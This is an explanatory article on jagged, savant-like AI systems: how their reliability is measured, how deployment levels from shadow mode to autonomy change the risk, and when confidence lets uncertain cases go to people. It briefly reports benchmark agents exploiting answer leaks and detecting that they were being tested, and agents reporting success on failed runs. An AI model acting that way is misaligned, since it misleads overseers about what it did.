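# Savant-like, error-prone AI: whether systems less reliable than people are useful in shadow mode or short autonomous runs

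## What is a savant-like AI, and what do shadow mode and a short autonomous run mean?

A savant-like AI is a system that performs above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, even when the tasks look similar. The usual examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. According to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, it also answered 50.1% of questions correctly on ClockBench, a test of 720 questions about 180 analogue clocks, compared with about 90% for people. The best score on that test was 50.6%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, according to Agarwal (2026), *AI models can correctly read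 analogue clocks only 50% of time*.

Newer models show a similar split, though the evidence is less clear than in the clock example. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of ordinary tax work from the data vendor Surge AI, the same model passes 4.8% of attempts and the best model passes 10.8%. The pass mark is high, at 95% of the grading points, and it is unclear how often a human accountant would reach it.

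Whether such a system is worth using depends a lot on how it is deployed. It can run alongside a human process without affecting it, do work that a person checks, or act alone for minutes or hours.

### Savants and strange intelligence

The term "savant" comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider. In "The Global Brain Argument" she uses it for AI systems that far exceed human ability in some applications but remain well below it in others. She counts today's chatbots among them. They can do more kinds of tasks than a chess program, yet they make mistakes on things that almost any adult can do. Schneider warns that an AI that behaves like an ordinary person may never come, even as a stage before superintelligence.

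Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, side with her against what they call the linear model, which assumes that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, they write, one could always build a Model X that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56 and a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives it a very different score. Intelligences can still be compared by their patterns of abilities. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it does not, and they expect AI to stay strange.

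Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore conclude that a bizarre failure at one task does not by itself show that a system lacks general ability, nor does a brilliant result at one task, such as an IQ test, show that it has it. Their main example of such a failure is image-recognition software that mislabels a photograph after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the software has no grasp of what it labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

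By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rule, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun both inferred too much in responding to a proof released in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He wrote the proof in the language Lean, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, 2026, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*).

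The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that people had named this problem in advance as the result to watch for. That weakens the suspicion that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but it doesn't show how widely the ability applies. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI danger, who extends the lesson only to "anything you can definitely test". A computer can check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable way to check whether a customer deserves a refund.

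A strange error is poor evidence about a system's general ability but very good evidence about its ability on the task where the error occurred. It is less clear what the error implies for similar tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. A manager who has watched a clerk settle a complicated claim can assume that the clerk will manage simple ones, but she would have to check whether a savant-like system could.

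The word "savant" alludes to savant syndrome, a label that many autistic people regard as deeply problematic because of the stereotypes attached to it, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain. When applied to software, the word refers only to a pattern of scores, not to people.

### Jaggedness, and one way to measure it

Researchers more often call this pattern jaggedness. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Writers have since applied the term to quite different kinds of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists these in a table and notes that systematic description is still at an early stage.

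The most exact definition comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from the fact that people are uneven too. A model counts as jagged only insofar as its strengths and weaknesses depart from the typical human pattern. To put a number on this, they take the model's score x on each task, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average:

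z = (x − μ) / σ

So z is the number of human spreads by which the model beats or trails the average person. Morris and colleagues cap it, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people on every task or equally far below them on every task, so a low index does not show that a model is good.

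The worked example uses two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition exam, the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives z = +1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which gives z = −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49 and the index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75%, so its z-scores are +2.29 and +0.47, its mean is 1.38 and its index is 0.91. On these figures, the later model is better and more even across the two tests.

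Morris and colleagues rightly offer this only as an illustration. With two tasks, the index is just half the distance between two scores, so a different second task gives a different answer. The scores also use different human baselines. The mathematics score is relative to strong competitors, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle score is relative to people in general. Against ordinary adults, both models would presumably hit the cap of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The tests also have ceilings. AIME has only 15 questions, and a model with perfect marks on both tests would get an index of about 0.47 however uneven it was elsewhere, so some of the apparent smoothing may be a ceiling effect.

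A larger problem in deploying a system is that its profile covers only the tasks somebody thought to list, and its weaknesses can be very narrow. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces a well-known example to a Mastodon post. Its writer asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a controlled version with seven models. Six of them preferred walking under all six phrasings, and across this and two similar scenarios those six got 9 of 108 prompts right. When the experimenters hid or neutralised the distance, every model moved towards driving, so the short distance was leading the models to neglect the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash.

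The wording around a question can matter as much as the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the car-wash question in 100 of 100 trials when the prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning, but failed in 20 of 20 when those instructions were inside a long production prompt. This makes it hard to say which result is the model's score on the task.

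We largely don't know why training produces such gaps, because nobody can list the intermediate steps a task requires in a big model. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* avoids this problem by using a small artificial task, in which predicting the next board of numbers requires computing a sum from the current one. The network learned the sums unevenly, and the gaps in what it learned explained some but not all of its wrong predictions. Commercial models may fail for the same reason, but that is a guess.

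Switching to another supplier's system may not help much either. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a range of systems and finds that their overall levels differ, but their relative strengths and weaknesses are much the same. It rates language and factual memory among the strongest abilities, and action planning and object permanence (keeping track of things out of view) among the weakest.

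AI's weak areas do improve, sometimes fast. About five years ago, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI model delighted researchers by scoring 55% on a set of school arithmetic problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models could not yet be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because at their speed they would then have produced a great many results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. By October, Mint reported that several hundred more open problems had been solved. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but allow that it may be an artefact of this stage of development.

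### Less reliable than whom?

Reliability means how consistently, predictably and safely a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Whether a system's reliability is sub-human can depend on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes the median of a human sample, across ten mental faculties. Morris and colleagues allow either adults in general or experts. For a deployment decision, the natural comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work, on an ordinary day. That person also makes mistakes. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, agents (models that use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal) succeed 66.3% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, puts this within 6 points of people, which implies that people fail more than a quarter of the tasks.

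Average performance can also hide the failures that matter. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 LessWrong post, contrasts machine-learning tests, which reward average performance, with driving, which requires good worst-case performance. The United States has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is about one fatal decision in ten billion.

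Commenters on the post objected to the estimate because drivers can correct most decisions with the next one, so few of the hundred are matters of life and death. They also pointed out that the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and disagreed about whether a machine should have to beat that average or a rested, attentive person. Another objection, more relevant to savant-like systems, was that people have shaped everyday jobs, roads and procedures around human mistakes. Much of the reliability comes from those arrangements, which may not catch the errors of a system that makes different mistakes.

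In the 2025 round of ClockBench, a clock-reading test, the best model's median error was an hour, compared with 3 minutes for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out a game's mechanics. A middling average can therefore come from a mixture of excellent attempts and very poor ones.

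The DeepMind index compares a model without tools to a person without tools, but hardly anyone works that way. A clerk has the order database and a calculator, and a deployed system usually has them too, so a fair comparison would give both their usual tools.

### Four levels of deployment

The same system can do very different amounts of damage depending on who acts, who checks, and when an error takes effect.

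| Level | Who acts | Who checks | When an error takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode (in medicine, a "silent trial") | A person; the system handles the same real cases, but its output goes only into a record | Someone who later compares the record with what happened | Never |
| Assistance | The system proposes or drafts; a person decides | That person, before anything happens | Only if the person lets it through |
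| Short autonomous run | The system, alone, for minutes or hours on a bounded task | A person who looks at the result | During the run, for anything the system can change directly; otherwise when the person accepts the result |
| Full autonomy | The system, case after case | Nobody checks individual results | At once |

The levels apply to individual tasks rather than whole products. A shop might let a system answer questions about opening hours unsupervised but keep it in shadow mode for payments. Even a fully autonomous system can have people involved. Waymo's driverless taxis make about 450,000 trips a week, by Stanford HAI's count, and off-site staff can take over when necessary.

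Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund headphones she bought 41 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days but refunds faulty goods for a year, and halfway down her message she mentions that the left side went silent in the second week. The system can reply politely in a dozen languages and calculate the tax to the cent, but it refuses the refund because 41 days is past the 30-day limit. This is much like the car-wash mistake because the system relies on an obvious number and overlooks the condition that decides the case.

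In shadow mode, a clerk reads the message, notices the fault and pays the refund. The system only records its refusal for later comparison with the clerk's decision, and the customer never learns of it. The shop saves no labour because the clerk still does all the work.

When the AI assists the clerk, he sees the refusal as a draft, perhaps with a paragraph citing the returns policy. He corrects it if he reads the customer's message, but if he reads only the draft, he may send the mistaken refusal as the shop's decision.

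In a short autonomous run, the clerk gives the system the morning's forty requests and comes back after twenty minutes. If the system only had permission to queue its decisions, he can still reverse the refusal. If it could send emails and move money, the customer has already received the refusal, and the clerk can only apologise and pay.

Under full autonomy, the AI sends the refusal within seconds of her message, and no one at the shop reads either one. The shop finds out only if she complains or an auditor happens to review her case, and she may just give up and throw the headphones away.

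## How do today's agents go wrong, and can the failures be foreseen?

A shop that uses an AI system to handle refund requests can tolerate many mistakes if it can predict which requests the system will get wrong. If the system always mishandles late returns of faulty goods, the shop can send those to a clerk. But if it mishandles one request in five with no consistent pattern, the clerk has to check everything. Both systems can have the same average success rate, which is usually the only figure a test reports.

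Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The paper takes its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

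### How the Princeton study worked

The study used two tests. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. Dropping the faulty tasks made most agents look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

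Each model attempted each task five times. The group set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero for models that have that setting. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with injected tool failures such as timeouts, and with changed data formats. The rewordings imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. After each task the agent had to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, searched the transcripts for broken rules.

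Rabanser and colleagues computed twelve metrics from these runs, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores being better. The ranges below come from the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the group keeps online.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
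| | Actions taken | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy that survives tool failures | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Share that survives changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Share that survives reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
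| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Closeness of each stated confidence to the actual result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that do occur | 0.39–0.88 |

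The overall reliability score is the plain average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The group excludes safety because an average would hide a rare disaster.

The GAIA set-up also had leaks, which the group found in an audit and closed for the final version. An agent could open a directory that held the correct answer in the same file as the question. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so agents could tell they were being tested. In many cases agents also browsed to public copies of the answers. The audit found bugs as well, including a missing piece of software that made agents fail every task with an Excel file. A bug like that lowers accuracy but raises measured consistency, because the agent fails every time.

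### Solving a task once and solving it every time

For outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of runs in which the agent solved a task, compute

(2p − 1)²

and average the result over all tasks. The score is 0 at p = 0.5, where success is a coin toss. It is 0.36 at p = 0.8 and 0.64 at p = 0.9, and it reaches 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

The February 2026 preprint calculated consistency incorrectly. Its estimate of the spread between runs exceeded the theoretical maximum whenever the five runs disagreed, and the formula then cut the score to 0. A task that an agent solved four times out of five therefore scored the same as one it solved three times out of five. Four readers independently noticed the error. The preprint's consistency figures are too low, and the group's original blog post still gives them.

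The corrected scores suggest that some failures can be foreseen. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would score about 0.49 on average over five runs. The most accurate agent on the tracker solves 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.85, so a large share of its failures must recur on the same tasks. Someone who knows which tasks those are can avoid giving them to the agent. The scores may be a little too high, since Rabanser and colleagues note that a temperature of zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need more randomness to do their best.

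Two other measures make the same distinction. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, they equal 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. At p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 32.8%.

*WRIT* (2026) estimates pass^k from recorded runs as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as the share in which at least one run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes and all ten contain at least one, so the estimates are 60% for pass^2 and 100% for pass@2.

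The right measure depends on whether anything can identify a good attempt. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a system that finds a proof in one of five attempts is very useful. A customer gets only one answer about her refund, so the shop needs the system to be right each time.

An agent may solve far more tasks at least once than it solves every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and several universities, ran 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. After each attempt, a program checked the database for wrong, missing or extra changes. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times.

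Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the study, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Opus 5 is therefore dependable on nearly half the tasks but not on the rest. Average success rates hide most of the difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a large open model. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, only 9 points lower, but solved 17.6% of the tasks every time.

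Smaller experiments show the same pattern. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fall two- to threefold when an agent must succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks repeatedly. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time, and a single run could not distinguish reliable passes from lucky ones. Here too, the task mattered more than the luck of the run, though luck mattered a good deal. About 78% of the variation in scores lay between tasks and 22% between runs of the same task.

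### Where the runs break down

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved tools. In these runs, a lookup found nothing or the system rejected an action because some condition was not met, and the agent didn't recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10.3% of failures, the agent completed a wrong change, such as editing the wrong customer's record. In 7.0% it left the customer's request unresolved, and in 2.9% it gathered the information but never acted. Tool failures made up nearly all failures for the strongest models, at 96.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. These labels describe what the transcripts show and don't establish why the failures happened.

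Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid-looking actions, and the agent sometimes reported success. A supervisor who skims the closing message would not notice the failure.

In the Princeton study, by contrast, agents coped well with tool failures, and most scores were close to 1. But its faults were mostly technical ones, such as timeouts and server errors. According to the pseudocode in the paper, the program that injected them also automatically retried each failed call up to three times. It injected a fault into 20% of calls, and by the stated recovery rates about one in ten of those faults remained after the retries, so an agent would have met a fault in roughly 2% of its calls. In the business tasks, the tool often worked correctly but returned an unwelcome answer. Retrying doesn't help there, because the agent has to work out what the answer means for its plan.

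Rewording the instructions reduced most agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. The agent most affected by rewording kept 76% of its accuracy, and the least affected kept 96%. Rabanser and colleagues found larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest that a slight misreading does limited harm in τ-bench's airline simulation, where only a few sequences of actions are possible, but can lead to an entirely different search in GAIA's open-web tasks.

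Success also depends heavily on the field of work. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of retail attempts and 8.3% of car-insurance attempts. Both kinds of task involve a customer, a policy document and a database, so a manager might well have expected a good retail agent to be a passable insurance agent.

### Has reliability barely improved?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA they are no more reliable.

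A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. It looks small on a scale that starts at 0 because even the worst agent scores 0.69.

The worst agent's reliability score is as high as it is partly because the metrics reward consistent failure. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, and most of that score must come from failing the same tasks in all five runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the same effect in a different experiment with ten models, where the weaker six varied no more on long tasks than on short ones because they failed uniformly. Robustness has a similar flaw. It compares an agent's accuracy under stress with its own accuracy in normal conditions, so an agent that fails nearly everything has little accuracy to lose, and the 16.7% agent gets 0.92. As agents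 improve, they lose the points they got for failing before they gain any for succeeding.

On the other hand, some of the measured gain in reliability may just reflect higher accuracy, even though the group designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. About three quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest overall scores comes from predictability, which the group measures by the Brier score. This is one minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that says "90%" after every task scores 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. Those two scores span nearly the whole range on the tracker.

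In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Accuracy might also get so high that the pattern of the remaining errors stops mattering. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. Reliability could also improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

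They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. By that standard, the gap between the worst and best agents on the tracker is a little over a third of one tenfold cut. But the overall score averages different kinds of quantities, and 0.87 isn't the probability of anything, so it's unclear what a tenfold cut in its shortfall would mean.

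On balance, the claim that the overall score "barely improves" is too strong, but the score is too muddled to support a much more optimistic one. The separate metrics are more useful. Calibration has clearly improved, and recent models break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence can be used to find its errors, is only 0.54 to 0.75 across agents. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is tied for the lowest discrimination score.

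### Confidence and whether it gives warning

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination, which statisticians call the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about success, and 1 when every success has a higher confidence than every failure.

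An agent that succeeds on 80% of refund requests and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. But its discrimination is 0.5, which is chance level, so its confidence scores don't help the shop decide which refunds to check. An agent that reports 99% confidence on its successes and 95% on its failures is badly overconfident, but the shop could catch every failure by reviewing all refunds scored below 97%.

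The two qualities have developed differently. On GAIA, most agents in the Princeton study become at least somewhat more accurate when they skip the tasks they are least confident about. On τ-bench, most do no better than if they skipped tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 show a modest benefit. The τ-bench results are rough because there are only 26 tasks, of which a good agent may fail about five. Still, τ-bench's customer-service setting is closer to the shop's.

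The group measured agents' confidence in the simplest way, by asking them after the task. Better methods exist, such as reading the model's internal probabilities, but companies that rent a leading model through its standard interface mostly can't use them.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a review at the end, even though the agent had less information, but the differences weren't always statistically significant. Agents were best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work instead of being asked whether it was right.

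Experience does not reliably correct overconfidence either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a record of their earlier successes and failures within the same session, in a setting where failed attempts were costly. Many models did not adjust, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did, which substantially improved their results.

### Handing the uncertain cases to people

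If a system's confidence helps predict whether it is right, a company can let the system handle the cases where it is confident and give the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, or escalation. How well it works depends almost entirely on discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose a system would get 800 of 1,000 tasks right, and it hands people any task that falls below a confidence threshold. The threshold is set to keep 70% of the successes, or 560 tasks. If the confidence signal is weak, 45% of the failures also clear the threshold, so the system keeps 650 tasks, gets 90 of them wrong (an error rate of 13.8%), and passes 350 to people. If the signal is strong, only 5% of the failures clear it, so the system keeps 570 tasks, gets 10 wrong (1.8%), and passes 430 to people. The system's average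 success rate across all 1,000 tasks is 80% in both cases.

If the signal could only be "above the threshold" or "below the threshold", its discrimination would be 0.625 in the weak version and 0.825 in the strong one. The first figure is in the middle of the range that the Princeton group measured, and none of their 15 agents comes near the second.

What the company ends up with also depends on the people. If the system keeps a share c of the cases and gets a fraction a of those right, and people get a fraction h of the rest right, the overall success rate is

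R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Suppose people correctly handle 90% of the cases they receive. The weak signal then leaves 125 errors in 1,000 cases and the strong signal 53, compared with 100 if people did all the cases. The company saves 65% of the labour with the weak signal but gets somewhat worse results. With the strong signal it saves 57% and gets clearly better results.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems' confidence predicts their mistakes on professional work. Most of the team is at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave 16 systems 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system returned a verdict and a confidence level. On the half of the audits used for tuning, accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 75.7%, and discrimination,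 which measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. Accuracy and discrimination were practically unrelated, so a more accurate system was no better at flagging its own mistakes.

The table sets four of the systems beside the worked example.

| System | Discrimination | Errors if it keeps every case | Share of cases kept | Errors among those kept |
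|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, weak signal | 0.625 | 20% | 65% | 13.8% |
| Worked example, strong signal | 0.825 | 20% | 57% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5, clinical audits | 0.65 | 24.3% | 50% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, clinical audits | 0.68 | 27.5% | 50% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, clinical audits | 0.71 | 33.6% | 50% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, clinical audits | 0.56 | 29.1% | 50% | 25.5% |

Even after handing over half of the audits, the best systems still get about one in six of the rest wrong. That is an improvement, but too many errors remain to leave those audits unread.

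Chatrath and colleagues then asked how much human review each system would need to reach a combined accuracy of 76%. They chose confidence thresholds on half of the audits and tested them on the other half. A system qualified only if they could be 95% confident that it met the target. Claude Sonnet 5 needed people to review 29.6% of the audits and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, although their accuracy without review was almost the same, at 72.5% and 72.8%. GLM-5.2, an open model, seemed to need the least review, at 10.9%, but it failed the test because its estimated accuracy of 76.2% was too close to the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five different confidence values and had no usable threshold, so people had to review every audit.

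For a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of the audits, largely because of how the study was set up. No clinicians reviewed anything; the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They also added a five-point safety margin when they chose the thresholds, which raised the effective target to 90%. The assumed reviewers would only just reach that by themselves, so there was almost no room for the system to work without review.

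Asking a model to check its own answers produces mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on small open models. When the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen answered a set of school science questions and kept the 80% of answers that its self-check rated most confident, 27.1% of those were wrong. The error rate was 36.9% when the answers were instead ranked by the average probability the model had assigned to their words. With a target error rate of 10%, the model could keep its answers to 46.3% of the questions using the self-check, but less than 1% using the probability ranking.

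On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, 39.5% of the 80% of answers kept by the self-check were still wrong, compared with 37.5% when answers were ranked by total probability instead. According to the paper, a self-check can do harm when the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Savant-like systems seem especially prone to this. Most models in the car-wash experiment made the same mistake under every phrasing, and a model checking its own answer would presumably repeat it.

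### Hard tasks and failing runs

A company can also predict failure from the task instead of from what the system reports about itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that used only fixed properties of software-repair tasks, available before any agent started. Its discrimination on unseen tasks was 0.841, about as good as that of systems that monitor the agent's work in detail. So a monitor that appears to detect an agent going wrong may only be detecting that the task is hard.

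That is enough for deciding who should get the task, but it doesn't help stop a particular run that is about to fail on a task the agent usually manages. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured both abilities in small, untrained agents that did household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents' confidence had a discrimination of 0.74 to 0.88 between different tasks and about 0.65 between runs of the same task. Counting how many steps the run had taken did better, at 0.68 to 0.75.

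Failures that recur are therefore easier to plan for, once someone has found them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, includes a group of tasks labelled "divert" on which 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. A company that knew this would not give an agent such tasks. To find out, it would need a record of real cases in which someone had established the right answer independently of the system.

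## Why does a short run succeed more often than a long one?

Agents finish short tasks far more often than long ones, and the simplest explanation is that a long task gives them more chances to go wrong. Task length is also one of the few warning signs a company can see before an agent starts.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a shop wants an agent to move its order records into a new database. The job takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils everything. The probability that the agent finishes correctly is

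0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With ten steps it would be 60%, and with a hundred it would be 0.6%.

Now suppose that a person or a program checks each step and gives the agent one more try whenever the step is wrong. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and the probability of finishing all 20 steps rises to 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95. The agent is no more accurate on each try, and on average it needs only one extra try in the whole job.

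This calculation assumes that the check catches every error and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If the check catches only half of the errors, the agent finishes correctly 59% of the time. If the check catches every error but second tries succeed only half the time, it finishes correctly 60% of the time. If the check catches only half of the errors and second tries succeed only half the time, this falls to 47%.

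Real agents have both weaknesses. They often repeat their mistakes. For example, most models recommended walking to the car wash however the question was phrased. Their mistakes also go unnoticed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

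The 36% figure can also be too low, because agents fix many mistakes after seeing an error message. So the calculation shows why length matters, but it can't predict how often an agent will finish a particular task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The steps in a real task are hard to count because two agents may take very different routes to the same result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert typically takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

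METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The group has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

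p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, T is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

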